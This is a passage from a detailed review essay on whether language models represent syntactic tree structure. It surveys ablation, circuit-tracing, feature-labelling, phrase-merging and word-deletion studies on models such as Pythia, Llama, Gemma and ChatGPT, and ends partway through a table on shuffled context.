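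The reported losses are for the same pattern used to choose the units, so they don't show how specific the damage is. If disabling the units for "himself" and "herself" also damaged the model's knowledge of idioms and capital cities, we would hesitate to call them grammatical units.

### Why one per cent is not an estimate

The researchers chose the 1% figure in this study, so it doesn't measure how much of a language model handles syntax. The same procedure would have returned 0.5% or 5% if they had asked for that. They also selected a separate 1% for each of the 67 patterns. Together, these sets could cover anywhere from 1% of the model, if they were all identical, to 67%, if no two shared a unit.

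The real total lies between these, because the sets overlap to very different degrees. Two patterns that both test whether a determiner matches its noun ("this vase", "these vases") share 86% of their units, while one pair of unrelated patterns shares 0.05%. No unit in any model belongs to all 67 sets, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma, belongs to 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the models have no general-purpose syntax units. We might expect a model that built one parse tree and used it for every grammatical decision to have some, but it could also store the tree in directions that don't line up with individual units, which this method would miss.

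Grammatical patterns generally share few units, with agreement as the main exception. On average, determiner-noun agreement patterns share 69% of their units with each other, subject-verb agreement patterns share 40%, and patterns in which words like "herself" agree with the nouns they refer to share 23%. Patterns from different kinds of agreement share 15% to 23%, while agreement and non-agreement patterns share only 6% to 8%.

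One control complicates the use of these figures as evidence for an abstract category of agreement. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to this swap shared 13% of their members with the agreement units, which is only slightly below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement and well above the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. So some of the overlap among agreement units may be a response to one word having changed into another, since many agreement pairs also differ by a single word ("vase" and "vases").

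Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated the search separately on the outputs of attention and the MLPs. Agreement relied mostly on the MLPs, while patterns that tend to connect distant words relied more on attention. The units for subject-verb agreement were mainly in the final layers, and the middle layers had few units for any pattern. Structural probes usually read trees best before the final layers. If the units that distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones are in different places from the trees that probes read, that could help explain why Agarwal and colleagues found such a weak link between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy.

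Some agreement units are shared across languages. In Gemma, English and Russian agreement patterns shared 10% of their units on average, and English and Chinese patterns shared 2%. For subject-verb agreement in 57 languages, the overlap was larger between languages with more similar syntax. This is consistent with models learning a mechanism from patterns of agreement and partly reusing it across languages, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism involves a tree.

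### Rules about structure and rules about position

A more direct way to look for trees is to compare rules that depend on sentence structure with rules that depend only on counting words. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, did this with six models, from Qwen 2 with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. They wrote three grammars of each kind in English, Italian and Japanese. Here are some of the English ones, with a version in invented words:

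| Rule | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: ordinary statement | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Hierarchical: passive | the poem is read by a professor | the poem is read by professor a |
| Linear: "doesn't" in fifth place | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Linear: statement in reverse | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |
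| Hierarchical, invented words | a wug ungos the snorfle | a wug ungos snorfle the |

Each prompt contained ten labelled examples and a new sentence, and the model had to answer yes or no. On English and Italian, all the models were more accurate with the hierarchical grammars.

To find the components responsible, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to the answer. Let $m$ be the gap between the scores of the two possible answers, $z$ the neuron's value on the test sentence, and $z'$ its value on the matching sentence with the opposite answer. The estimated effect of swapping one value for the other is

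$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\,(z' - z)$$

This approximation covers all the neurons in three passes through the network, whereas swapping them one at a time would take one pass per neuron. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues again kept the top 1% of neurons. In all three languages, pairs of hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these neurons than pairs of one hierarchical and one linear grammar.

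They then disabled the neurons by replacing their values with their averages. Disabling the hierarchical set reduced accuracy on hierarchical grammars significantly more than disabling the linear set did, and the linear set had the larger effect on linear grammars. Disabling random neurons had the least effect. The linear set was originally about twice as large because the linear grammars had less in common, so the researchers cut it down to make the comparison fair.

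The separation was clear in Mistral, the two Llama 3.1 models and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, but not in Llama 2 or the smallest Qwen, and it was unreliable in Japanese. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that models specialise more as they and their training data grow. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, more than the Qwen model that showed a clear separation.

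The two sets of neurons might only separate familiar English from strange English, since "a woman reads a chapter" resembles the training data and "chapter a reads woman a" does not. The invented words were meant to rule this out. Accuracy was much closer to chance on sentences made of these words, but the neurons for hierarchical English grammars overlapped strongly with those for hierarchical grammars with invented words. Disabling the English set also reduced accuracy on the invented sentences.

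However, the invented sentences keep the real words "a" and "the". In English, every sentence that breaks a hierarchical rule ends in one of these articles, because the researchers made it by swapping the last two words. A model could therefore label all of them correctly by checking whether the last word is an article, which is a rule about position and requires no tree. The same check works on the invented sentences, so the neurons that the hierarchical grammars share may only detect a misplaced article. The linear grammars contain several different errors, so we would expect them to share fewer neurons even if the model doesn't treat hierarchy specially.

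The experiment shows that models use partly different components for ordinary grammar and for arbitrary rules about word position. Connecting those components with trees would require ungrammatical sentences whose errors can be detected only from their structure, such as "the keys to the cabinet is gone".

### How a plural noun reaches its verb

Researchers have also traced the mechanisms behind agreement errors of that kind in the most detail. Kryvosheieva and colleagues date this work back to 2019, when Lakretz and colleagues disabled units in a recurrent network and identified some that were responsible for number agreement. In 2022, Mueller, Xia and Linzen studied the same rule by altering the values of individual neurons in multilingual models. In 2024, Marks and colleagues isolated small circuits of features that support number agreement.

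In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced grammatical number from the noun to the verb in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model that writes grammatical English but often gets facts wrong. To find the model's features, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few dozen features chosen from thousands.

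They measured the model's preference for singular or plural verbs over 367 pairs such as "is" and "are". They used many pairs because a feature that affects only "has" and "have" may be about tense rather than number. To test whether one feature drives another, they took the first feature's value from a singular sentence, put it into the matching plural sentence, and measured how far the second feature moved:

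$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{value after the swap} - \text{plural value}}{\text{singular value} - \text{plural value}}$$

If the second feature is normally 4 in the plural sentence and 0 in the singular one, and the swap lowers it to 1, the strength is (1 − 4)/(0 − 4), or 0.75.

Take "The dogs that the woman sees", where the next word could be "are". The signal travels like this:

1. The vector for "dogs" contains plural features before the first layer has done anything, because the model has a separate token for "dogs". The MLP in the first layer turns these into a plural-noun feature.
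2. In the last layer, attention moves the information directly from "dogs" to "sees", where it activates a feature that promotes plural verbs. The strength of the link between the two features is 0.75, and a single attention head carries 56% of it.
3. A second route has two stages. Attention in the third layer copies the number of "dogs" to the next token, "that". Attention in the fifth layer then takes it from there to later tokens, where it activates a different plural-verb feature.
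4. At the output, these signals work mainly by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default.

In "The dog" or "The man that the dog", the last token is the noun that controls the verb, so the MLPs can determine the verb's form at that token without attention.

Singular seems to be the default. In most tests, Solinsky and Pakhomov found features with high values for plural nouns and none with high values for singular ones. Removing the plural signal from a plural noun also had a larger effect than adding it to a singular noun. They checked the input vectors of two larger models and again found mostly plural features. In sentences like the one about the dogs, removing the main plural feature in Gemma 2 2B accounted for 56% of the difference between singular and plural, while adding it accounted for 26%. But in Llama 3.1 8B, adding it had the larger effect, 69% compared with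 46%. They traced the full route only in the small model.

### The tree, or a signal passed forward?

A model that follows the tree would use the number of "dogs" to predict the verb of the main clause, but not the verb inside the relative clause. In Pythia-70M, however, when the main subject is plural, the plural-verb feature from the second route is active on every token of the relative clause, even where no verb for that subject could come next. Solinsky and Pakhomov call this a "sprays and prays" approach.

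Any left-to-right parser, including one with a stack, has to store the fact that "dogs" is plural until the main verb arrives, so carrying the number through the relative clause isn't evidence against a tree. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb belongs to "minister" and should be singular, but the plural signal from "lawyers" is already there and makes a plural verb more likely. This interference does count against a tree, because a stack would have kept "lawyers" from affecting the choice of verb until the relative clause was over. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature that carries the plural signal, much of the interference went away.

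The model still has to get the grammatical number from the right noun, and a parse would be most useful for this step. The attention head that connects "dogs" with "sees" has to ignore "woman". Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a feature that marks the subject and directs the head's attention to it. They disabled 1,024 candidate features, one at a time, in the head's query vector (the part of the calculation that determines what a token attends to). This weakened the link by more than half in 11.0% of cases, compared with 11.6% when they removed random directions. The candidate features therefore mattered no more than random directions, and nobody knows how this head finds the subject.

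The head may not need a tree to find the main subject. In all these test sentences, the main subject is the first noun, and within each set it is always at the same position. The head could attend to the first noun by default and switch to the nearest one directly after "that the minister". A sentence beginning "Behind the houses the dog" would test whether the head follows this rule or uses a tree, because the first noun is plural and the subject is singular. If the head attended to "dog" there, and to the subject across many other arrangements of phrases, its behavior would be much harder to explain without something like a parse.

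So far, a grammatical number signal passed forward to later words explains more of what researchers have observed in Pythia-70M than a tree does. The model may handle subject-verb agreement, the rule linguists use most often to demonstrate hierarchy, with a few copied features and an attention pattern that remains unexplained. Larger models may do it differently, especially since the features for number were fewer and more general in Gemma and Llama.

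### Sorting features into types

The plural features in Pythia-70M show why grammatical features are hard to count. One responds most to plural words for people and groups, such as "women", "teachers" and "companies", another to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third to words to do with art, learning and religion. All of them also affect the form of the verb, so it is unclear whether to count a feature like the first as syntactic or semantic. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found pairs of features that behaved almost identically and suspect that their tool had split single features in two, in which case a count would include both halves.

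Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, sorted features this way on a large scale. They wanted to know which features of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B best predict brain activity in people who are listening to stories. For every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL, they extracted 16,384 features and gave each one exactly one label. The shares, in per cent, change a great deal from layer to layer:

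| Layer (of 48) | Semantic | Syntactic | Lexical | Prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 22 | 55 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 18 | 27 | 38 | 9 | 8 |
| 24 | 41 | 22 | 11 | 18 | 8 |
| 44 | 22 | 13 | 5 | 37 | 23 |

At layer 24, where GPT-2 XL predicts brain activity best, 41% of the features are semantic, 22% syntactic and 11% lexical. Across the layers examined, the syntactic share ranges from 13% to 27%. This is probably the closest that published work comes to the fraction the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

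GPT-4 labeled each feature based on the 20 tokens that activated it most strongly, each shown with five tokens of context. Its instructions were to label a feature semantic if the tokens shared some meaning, syntactic if they shared a grammatical role, and lexical if they shared a surface form. A feature counted as "prediction" if its activity had a correlation above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next word. Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. They disagreed with 14% of the labels overall and moved 11% of the semantic features to another category.

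That is fairly good agreement, but people can agree on how to apply a rule that could just as well have been different. Guo and colleagues give examples of each type:

- A "semantic" feature responds to "believed", "wanted", "thought", "decided" and "agreed". These words describe mental states. They are also verbs that can take a clause as their object, which is a grammatical property.
- A "lexical" feature responds to endings such as "-ment" and "-ness". These are spellings, but they also mark a word as a noun.
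- A "syntactic" feature responds to "who", "that", "which", "where" and "when". These words introduce relative clauses, though a feature that simply recognised a short list of words would look the same.

Two other sorting rules would be reasonable. One would count doubtful cases as grammar, which would move the first two into the syntactic column. The other is stricter and would require a feature to respond to a word's role in its particular sentence, which might remove the third from that column.

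The cut-off for "prediction" has a similar effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the semantic share from 41% to 37%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 44%, without any change to the model.

The 22% syntactic share is a share of the features in the list, with each feature counted once regardless of how often it is active. Only about 50 of the 16,384 features are active on a typical token, and a feature for relative pronouns will be active far more often than one for a rare topic. If we counted active features on ordinary text instead, the syntactic share could be considerably higher or lower. Guo and colleagues report that the semantic features make up 41% of the list but account for 52% of the variance in feature activity.

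Even if researchers agreed on the share of features that respond to grammar, that share would measure grammar in general, not tree structure. A feature can respond to nouns or relative pronouns without any information about which phrase contains which. Guo and colleagues disabled each type of feature, but they measured the effect on predicting brain activity, not on GPT-2's own output.

### Neurons that follow the rhythm of a sentence

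*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (An, Song and colleagues, 2025) classifies neurons without anyone having to interpret them, using a method that also comes from brain research. When people hear four syllables a second, and every four syllables form a sentence made of two phrases, some of their brain activity rises and falls once per sentence and some twice. An and colleagues ran together many four-word sentences like "fat rat sensed fear" and recorded each MLP neuron's activity at every word. They used a Fourier transform to find neurons whose activity repeated every four words (once per sentence) or every two words (once per phrase).

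An and colleagues first selected neurons whose rhythm was stronger than in almost all of 1,000 random shuffles of the neuron's own activity. These neurons were spread almost evenly over the layers, so the researchers added a second test. They measured how much stronger each neuron's rhythm was on normal sentences than on sentences with their words in random order, and kept the neurons for which this difference was at least two standard deviations above the average.

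In the layer with the highest share, these "sentence" and "phrase" neurons made up 27% of the total in Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. An and colleagues suggest that the newer versions may use some neurons for more advanced abilities instead of syntax.

The second test makes that interpretation doubtful, because it compares each neuron with the model's own average. In any set of numbers, at most a fifth can be two standard deviations or more above the mean, and if the numbers follow a bell curve, about 2.3% will be. The test therefore largely determines how many neurons qualify for each rhythm, whatever the model does with syntax. Their distribution across layers can still differ, so Llama 3.1 could have as many qualifying neurons as Llama 2 but a much lower peak, just because they are spread over more layers.

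The sentences cause a further problem. Nearly all of them have the same sequence of word classes, so a neuron that responded only to verbs, or only to nouns, would have a regular rhythm too:

| | fat | rat | sensed | fear | old | kings | gave | speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to verbs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Responds to nouns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

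The noun neuron's activity repeats every two words, so it would count as a phrase neuron. The verb neuron's activity repeats every four words, but a short pulse always produces faster rhythms as well as its basic one. A Fourier transform of this activity therefore has equally strong peaks at the sentence and phrase rhythms, so the verb neuron would count as both a sentence neuron and a phrase neuron. This might partly explain why sentence and phrase neurons turned up in the same layers, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99 across the six models. An and colleagues take those correlations as a sign that the models process sentences and phrases by similar mechanisms.

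An and colleagues knew that repeated word classes can produce such peaks, so they included versions of the sentences with the words shuffled. But shuffling destroys both the phrases and the regular positions of nouns and verbs, so it can't distinguish a neuron that responds to phrases from one that responds to nouns. The Chinese sentences behind the percentages have much the same layout, with the verb in third place. A better test would use sentences with phrases of the same length but varied word classes, such as "she left | very early" next to "fat rat | sensed fear". An and colleagues also did not disable any of the neurons, so it is unknown whether the models need them to get grammar right.

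## Whether models treat phrases as units

Recordings of a model's neurons as it read four-word sentences could not show whether the neurons were responding to phrases or to nouns. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) used a blunter test, forcing models to handle each phrase as a single item and checking whether they still gave the right answers. The researchers concluded that models do not reliably build phrases. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) had people and language models remove words from sentences, and found that both tend to remove whole phrases.

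### Merging a phrase into one vector

In a method called constituent-aware pooling, Aljaafari and colleagues run the model as usual up to a chosen layer, replace each group of vectors with a single one, and let the remaining layers work on the shorter sequence. At the word level, a group is the tokens of one word. A tokeniser might split "ornamentation" into "ornament" and "ation", for example, giving the word two vectors to combine. At the phrase level, a group is all the tokens of a phrase found by an automatic parser, such as "embellishment or ornamentation" in the prompt "lacking embellishment or ornamentation is called a", where the right answer is "plain".

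They tried four ways of merging. If two tokens have the vectors (4, 0) and (2, 6), the results are:

| Method | Merged vector |
|---|---|
| Average | (3, 3) |
| Sum | (6, 6) |
| Maximum of each coordinate | (4, 6) |
| Keep only the last token | (2, 6) |

If a model has already combined the parts of a phrase into a stable unit, merging them should do little harm.

The eight models were two sizes of GPT-2, one Gemma, two Llama 3 and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. They had to name the word that fits a definition, give a synonym ("joyful" for "happy") or give a more general term ("animal" for "cat"). The unaltered models got most of these wrong. Llama3-8B, for example, found the right word for 25% of the definitions. The researchers tested merging only on the items each model had got right, so accuracy starts at 100% and a drop of 25 points means the model lost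 a quarter of its correct answers.

These are the drops for Llama3-8B when the researchers averaged the tokens of each **word**, in percentage points:

| Task | Near the first layer | A quarter of the way up | Three quarters up | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for a definition | 24.99 | 5.87 | 3.40 | 1.77 |
| Synonym | 99.90 | 83.50 | 50.55 | 9.96 |
| More general term | 99.99 | 76.97 | 24.39 | 4.49 |

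The results depend heavily on the method of merging. When the researchers kept only the last token of each word, Llama3-8B's score on definitions fell by 99.97 points near the first layer and by 60.40 points three quarters of the way through the model.

There are no **phrase**-level figures for Llama 3 or Gemma, because merging phrases made their output unusable. For two of the other models, the drops on the definition task were:

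| Model | What was merged, and how | Near the first layer | A quarter up | Three quarters up | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Words, average | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| | Phrases, average | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| | Phrases, last token | 89.2 | 88.2 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 large | Words, average | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| | Phrases, average | 89.9 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
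| | Phrases, last token | 91.1 | 86.3 | 32.8 | 2.1 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that language models "do not reliably internalise hierarchical syntactic structures". They argue that models often keep processing tokens separately well into the middle layers, rather than steadily building up meaning from tokens to phrases, and that no single layer combines the tokens. They explain this by arguing that neighbouring tokens carry different information, so merging them early would lose some of what is needed to predict the next word, which favours keeping them separate for as long as possible. This explanation is plausible but theoretical, and they did not measure how much information neighbouring vectors share.

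### Other reasons why merging does harm

Merging can also cause a large drop in correct answers when it only joins the pieces of a word, without using a sentence tree. On the synonym task, Llama3-8B lost over 80% of its correct answers when word pieces were merged a quarter of the way through its layers. A large drop therefore doesn't show that a model lacks units of the kind merged, since the same reasoning would imply that Llama3-8B has no words at that layer.

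The phrase-level drops are larger than the word-level ones on definitions, but phrase merging also removes far more tokens. Most words in these definitions are a single token in Qwen and GPT-2, so merging words shortened the prompts by only about 3%. The merged phrases may have been very long. Aljaafari and colleagues describe the largest phrases in a sentence, the ones directly below the root of the tree, as the default level of parsing. If they merged at that level, all of "lacking embellishment or ornamentation" became a single vector. Near the first layer, the model has barely begun to combine these words, and their average doesn't preserve their order. A 94-point loss there would therefore be unsurprising even if the model formed perfect phrases in later layers.

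Nearly all the harm from averaging at the last layer seems to come from changing the final token's vector, which has nothing to do with how the model stores the definition. A language model predicts the next word from that vector, here the one for the "a" in "is called a". If the parser groups "a" with "called", averaging mixes their vectors. Keeping only the last token of each phrase leaves the final vector unchanged, and Qwen2.5-3B then lost 2.4 points instead of 62.2.

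By three quarters of the way up the layers, most of the relevant information from the definition may already have reached the final token. Merging the definition after that would do little harm whether or not its phrases were units, so the smaller losses in later layers may not be a sign that phrases have formed by then.

The later layers also receive vectors unlike any they met in training. Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls for this, all on the definition task, with models they had trained further on that task, and only at the word level:

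- They rescaled the merged vectors to a normal length. Accuracy changed by less than three points in five of six cases, so unusual length is not the main problem.
- They put a copy of the merged vector at every original position, so that the sequence kept its length. In GPT-2 large, a quarter of the way up, accuracy fell from 92.3% with ordinary merging to 9.7%. This is a strange result, because most tokens in the definitions are whole words and should not have changed at all.
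- They merged random groups of tokens. In Llama3-3B, a quarter of the way up, accuracy was 39.0%, compared with 68.9% for real words.

They take the last result as confirmation that merging does harm because of linguistic structure and not because the inputs are unusual. It seems instead to show that the pieces of a word are closer to being a unit than random tokens are. The same comparison for phrases would have been the most useful experiment in the study. If performance dropped much less after merging "for eating" than after merging "eating by", the model would be treating phrases as special, however large both drops were. Without that comparison, the phrase-level drops show that a model needs more than one vector per phrase, but not whether it recognises phrases.

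Further training on the definition task also made merging less harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaging phrases three quarters of the way up the model lowered performance by 64.6 points before this training and by 14.7 after it. It seems more likely that three passes through a set of dictionary definitions made the model's answers more robust in general, though they could have taught it to form phrases.

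The parser also adds some uncertainty. It correctly identified 95.6% of the largest phrases in a test on sentences from another collection, but nobody checked how well it handles prompts like "lacking embellishment or ornamentation is called a", which is not a normal sentence.

### Deleting words by example

Liu and colleagues looked only at answers, not at the models' vectors. They told participants that a man called John has a special way of speaking and says "She had" instead of "She had an idea". They then asked what John would say instead of "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" deletes "some orders", which is a constituent, while "We put some" deletes "orders together", which is not. The instructions don't mention phrases or deletion, and the single example fits many rules.

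The main experiments had 30 people per language, each with 24 sentences, and an early version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with 7,200 tests per language. Most sentences came from English and Chinese treebanks. The exact rates for ChatGPT on these are in the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the published version of the study. The table gives the share of answers that deleted a whole constituent:

| Sentences | People | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, Chinese |
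|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank; the example deletes a noun phrase after a verb | Often below 75% | 62% | 47% |
| Treebank; the example deletes any constituent | Often below 75% | 55% | 48% |
| Simple sentences with the same structure in both languages | 93% (English), 97% (Chinese) | 87% | 43% |

All these rates were significantly above chance, but chance is not very low. A nine-word sentence contains 45 strings of neighbouring words, and a binary tree makes 17 of them (38%) constituents, counting single words and the whole sentence. Treebank trees are often flatter and have fewer constituents. In Chinese, ChatGPT deleted a constituent less than half the time. With more examples, its success rate on the first kind of sentence rose to 78% in English but only to 52% in Chinese. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave results broadly similar to ChatGPT's.

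On the first kind of sentence, people only rarely deleted several words that did not form a constituent (7.3% of tests). In 17.2% of tests, they did something else, such as adding or reordering words. The wording of the task affected ChatGPT's answers more than people's. When the prompt attributed the odd sentences to a man who had had a stroke, ChatGPT sometimes added "uh" and "um".

### Rules based on position

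Liu and colleagues tested whether word positions could explain the answers by training a small recurrent network that received each word's meaning and position. The network did no better than chance after one example and needed about 50 to match people and ChatGPT on the noun-phrase task. The published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), replaced this network with an untrained GPT-2, which needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT and about 500 to match people.

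This comparison is weak because neither network had learned any language beforehand, so each had to learn what it means to copy a sentence with some words missing. ChatGPT already knew how to follow an example. The result shows that one example is not enough to learn the task from scratch, but a model with ChatGPT's training might still solve it by word position.

Some simple position rules would in fact score very well. Suppose that John turns "She had an idea" into "She had", and the new sentence is "The accident happened on Saturday night":

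| Rule | Words deleted | Constituent? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the last two words | Saturday night | Yes |
| Keep the first two words | happened on Saturday night | Yes |
| Delete the same kind of phrase (a noun phrase) | Saturday night | Yes |
| Delete whatever phrase comes directly after the verb | on Saturday night | Yes |

English phrases tend to branch to the right, so cutting off the end of a sentence often removes a constituent by chance. The sentence "We put some orders together" distinguishes the rules because neither position rule deletes a constituent there, but many of the test sentences are more like the one about the accident, which doesn't distinguish them.

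The published version also tested how well single measures distinguish real deletions from random strings. The best measure was whether the string is a constituent, except for ChatGPT in Chinese, where two measures based on dependency trees did about as well. The string's length and starting position did worse. Neither shows whether the string runs to the end of the sentence, so the test does not rule out a tendency to cut off the end. Liu and colleagues have put their sentences and responses online, so anyone could check how often people and models delete a constituent from the middle of a sentence.

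The comparison between English and Chinese is better evidence that models treat phrases as units. In English, both people and ChatGPT usually preferred to delete the whole phrase after the verb, such as "on Saturday night", but in Chinese they preferred to delete only the noun phrase. This difference remained when the sentences had the same structure and word order in both languages, and native Chinese speakers switched to the English preference when they took the test in English. A habit of deleting the end of the sentence would not explain why the preference differs between languages. The untrained GPT-2 favoured deleting the noun phrase in both languages, even after thousands of examples.

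When a verb and preposition often occur together, as in "look at", people and ChatGPT were also more likely to keep both and delete only the noun phrase. The correlation across sentences was 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. A treebank gives "look at the window" and "happen on Saturday night" the same structure, so this looks more like the effect of the familiar chunks that Frank, Bod and Christiansen described than of a rule of grammar.

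### Rebuilding a tree from deletions

People and models delete different parts of the same sentence when shown different examples, and Liu and colleagues used these deletions to rebuild whole trees. In their illustration, the sentence is "John found the cat", and "the cat" is deleted in 53% of tests, "found the cat" in 44% and "John found" in 3%. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings as phrases, so it explains 97% of the deletions, while [[John found] [the cat]] explains only 56%. A search algorithm finds the binary tree that explains the most deletions.

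The real responses covered 60 sentences per language for ChatGPT and 12 for people. The best trees explained about 80% of the deletions and matched the treebank trees better than trees built from random deletions did. Liu and colleagues did not report a comparison with right-branching trees, which had beaten Murty and colleagues' tree projections on two of three datasets. The 80% is a share of the answers in one unusual task, and the researchers chose each tree to fit those same answers, so it doesn't measure how much of a model's computation involves trees.

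A reader of Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) also objected that recognising one constituent is different from representing a whole nested tree. This seems right, because ChatGPT deleted "the cat" in one test and "found the cat" in another, and never had to keep track of both phrases at once. The rebuilt tree combines hundreds of separate answers, each of which required recognising only one phrase.

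ChatGPT does not seem to have solved the task by recalling parses from grammar books. When the researchers asked it to write out the trees, those trees matched the treebank about as well as the trees derived from its deletions, but explained people's deletions less well. ChatGPT also deleted constituents in more than 70% of tests with nonsense sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", when the example had a similar structure.

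### A task that invites phrases

In every example, John leaves out a complete constituent. A reviewer asked what would happen if he left out something else, and suggested that people might still prefer constituents. The researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that they would not expect this. The experiment therefore shows that people and models can find another phrase after seeing one removed, but not that they divide every sentence into phrases without being asked. The same reviewer objected that guessing John's habits is not everyday language use. In response, the researchers changed "active language use" to the weaker claim that tree structure can "actively contribute to behavior".

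Results on ambiguous sentences give another reason for caution. In "The guy caught the rat with a scar", the words "the rat with a scar" form a constituent. In "The guy caught the rat with a trap", the guy has the trap, so "the rat with a trap" is not a constituent on the sensible reading. If participants used the parse needed to understand each sentence, they should delete this string more often in the scar sentence. Native English speakers showed no significant difference, and ChatGPT deleted it slightly more often in the trap sentence. The task may therefore measure which strings look like phrases more than it measures the tree that a person or model uses to work out who did what.

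### Phrase boundaries without phrase vectors

Both results can be true of the same model, because marking where a phrase begins and ends takes much less information than storing the phrase in one vector. There are only 14 binary trees for five words, so identifying the correct one takes fewer than four bits. Identifying the five words takes about 78 bits if each comes from a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely words. A model could mark "apples" as the end of a noun phrase that began at "the", and leave "red" in its own vector, where later attention heads can read it.

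A model that tracks phrase boundaries but keeps a separate vector for each word would do well at deleting a phrase. Deletion requires finding the phrase's first and last words and then copying the remaining words one at a time, which is easier if each still has its own vector. The model would do badly after a phrase's vectors were merged into one. Averaging the vectors for "the", "red" and "apples" destroys the separate vectors that later layers use, even if the phrase's boundaries were clear beforehand.

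Other methods don't settle whether a model treats phrases as units. Structural probes recover links between words, each of which keeps its own vector. Span contextual invariance measures how much a phrase's vectors depend on the rest of the sentence, but this dependence could be low even if the model never combines those vectors. Liu and Neubig showed that a phrase's vector can be partly predicted from the vectors of its halves, but they didn't show that later layers could work from the phrase's vector alone.

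The distinction affects whether a tree-structured network could replace a model's computation, because such a network passes only one vector per phrase up the tree. If a model can identify phrase boundaries but needs a separate vector for each word, trees would help explain its attention patterns, but a tree-structured network could not replace it. A fairer merging test would compare phrases with non-phrase strings of the same length, leave the end of the prompt unmerged, and briefly retrain the later layers to accept merged vectors. If the model still could not work with one vector per phrase, running the deletion task on it would show whether it can nevertheless find phrase boundaries.

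## How much word order and built-in trees matter to prediction

A model may be able to find phrase boundaries even if doing so barely improves its next-word predictions. Researchers can test how much structure helps by removing it from a model, or building it in, and measuring how much the prediction loss changes.

They were building it in long before transformers existed. In 1998, Chelba and Jelinek, in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Language Modeling*, considered how a model might predict "after" in a news report that begins like this:

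> "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents after"

The standard language model of the time was the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. To predict "after" here, it would use "7" and "cents", which hardly help. The useful word is "ended", seven words back. A parser that reads from left to right can already have grouped "ended with a loss of 7 cents" into one phrase, with "ended" as its headword, the word that best represents it. The phrase before it, "the contract", has the headword "contract". Chelba and Jelinek's model predicts the next word from the two most recent headwords, so it predicts "after" from "contract" and "ended". If the parser grouped nothing until the end of the sentence, those headwords would be the last two words, and the model would be a trigram model.

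The model doesn't know the correct parse $T$ in advance. It keeps many possible parses of the words so far, $W$, and averages their predictions:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid W) = \sum_T P(\text{next word} \mid W, T)\; P(T \mid W)$$

Using the best parse of the whole sentence would be cheating, because that parse depends on words the model has not reached yet.

When trained on about a million words of newspaper text, the trigram model had a perplexity of 167.1 and the parsing model had 158.3. A mixture of the two had a perplexity of 148.9, 11% lower than the trigram model alone. The mixture's loss was 7.22 bits per word, about 2% lower than the trigram model's 7.39.

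A transformer can reach "ended" through attention, without a parse, so its architecture already provides much of what the parser gave the trigram model. An attention head still has to pick out "ended" rather than "loss", and a parse might help with that, but we should expect a parser to improve a transformer less than it improved the trigram model.

### Shuffling distant text

In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained small GPT-2-style models on English Wikipedia, damaged the structure of the more distant part of the context, and measured how much of its benefit to prediction remained. They trained new models for each kind of damage because a model trained only on normal text may predict shuffled text poorly just from unfamiliarity.

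Each model read 512 tokens of damaged text and then up to 512 tokens of normal text. Only predictions in the normal part counted. If $L$ is the prediction loss there, the share of usable information that the damage removes is

$$\frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss without the distant text and $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with it undamaged. The results were:

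| Change to the distant text | Information lost, first 256 normal tokens | Information lost, next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into three-word pieces and shuffle the pieces | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the pieces only within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each piece | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |
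| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
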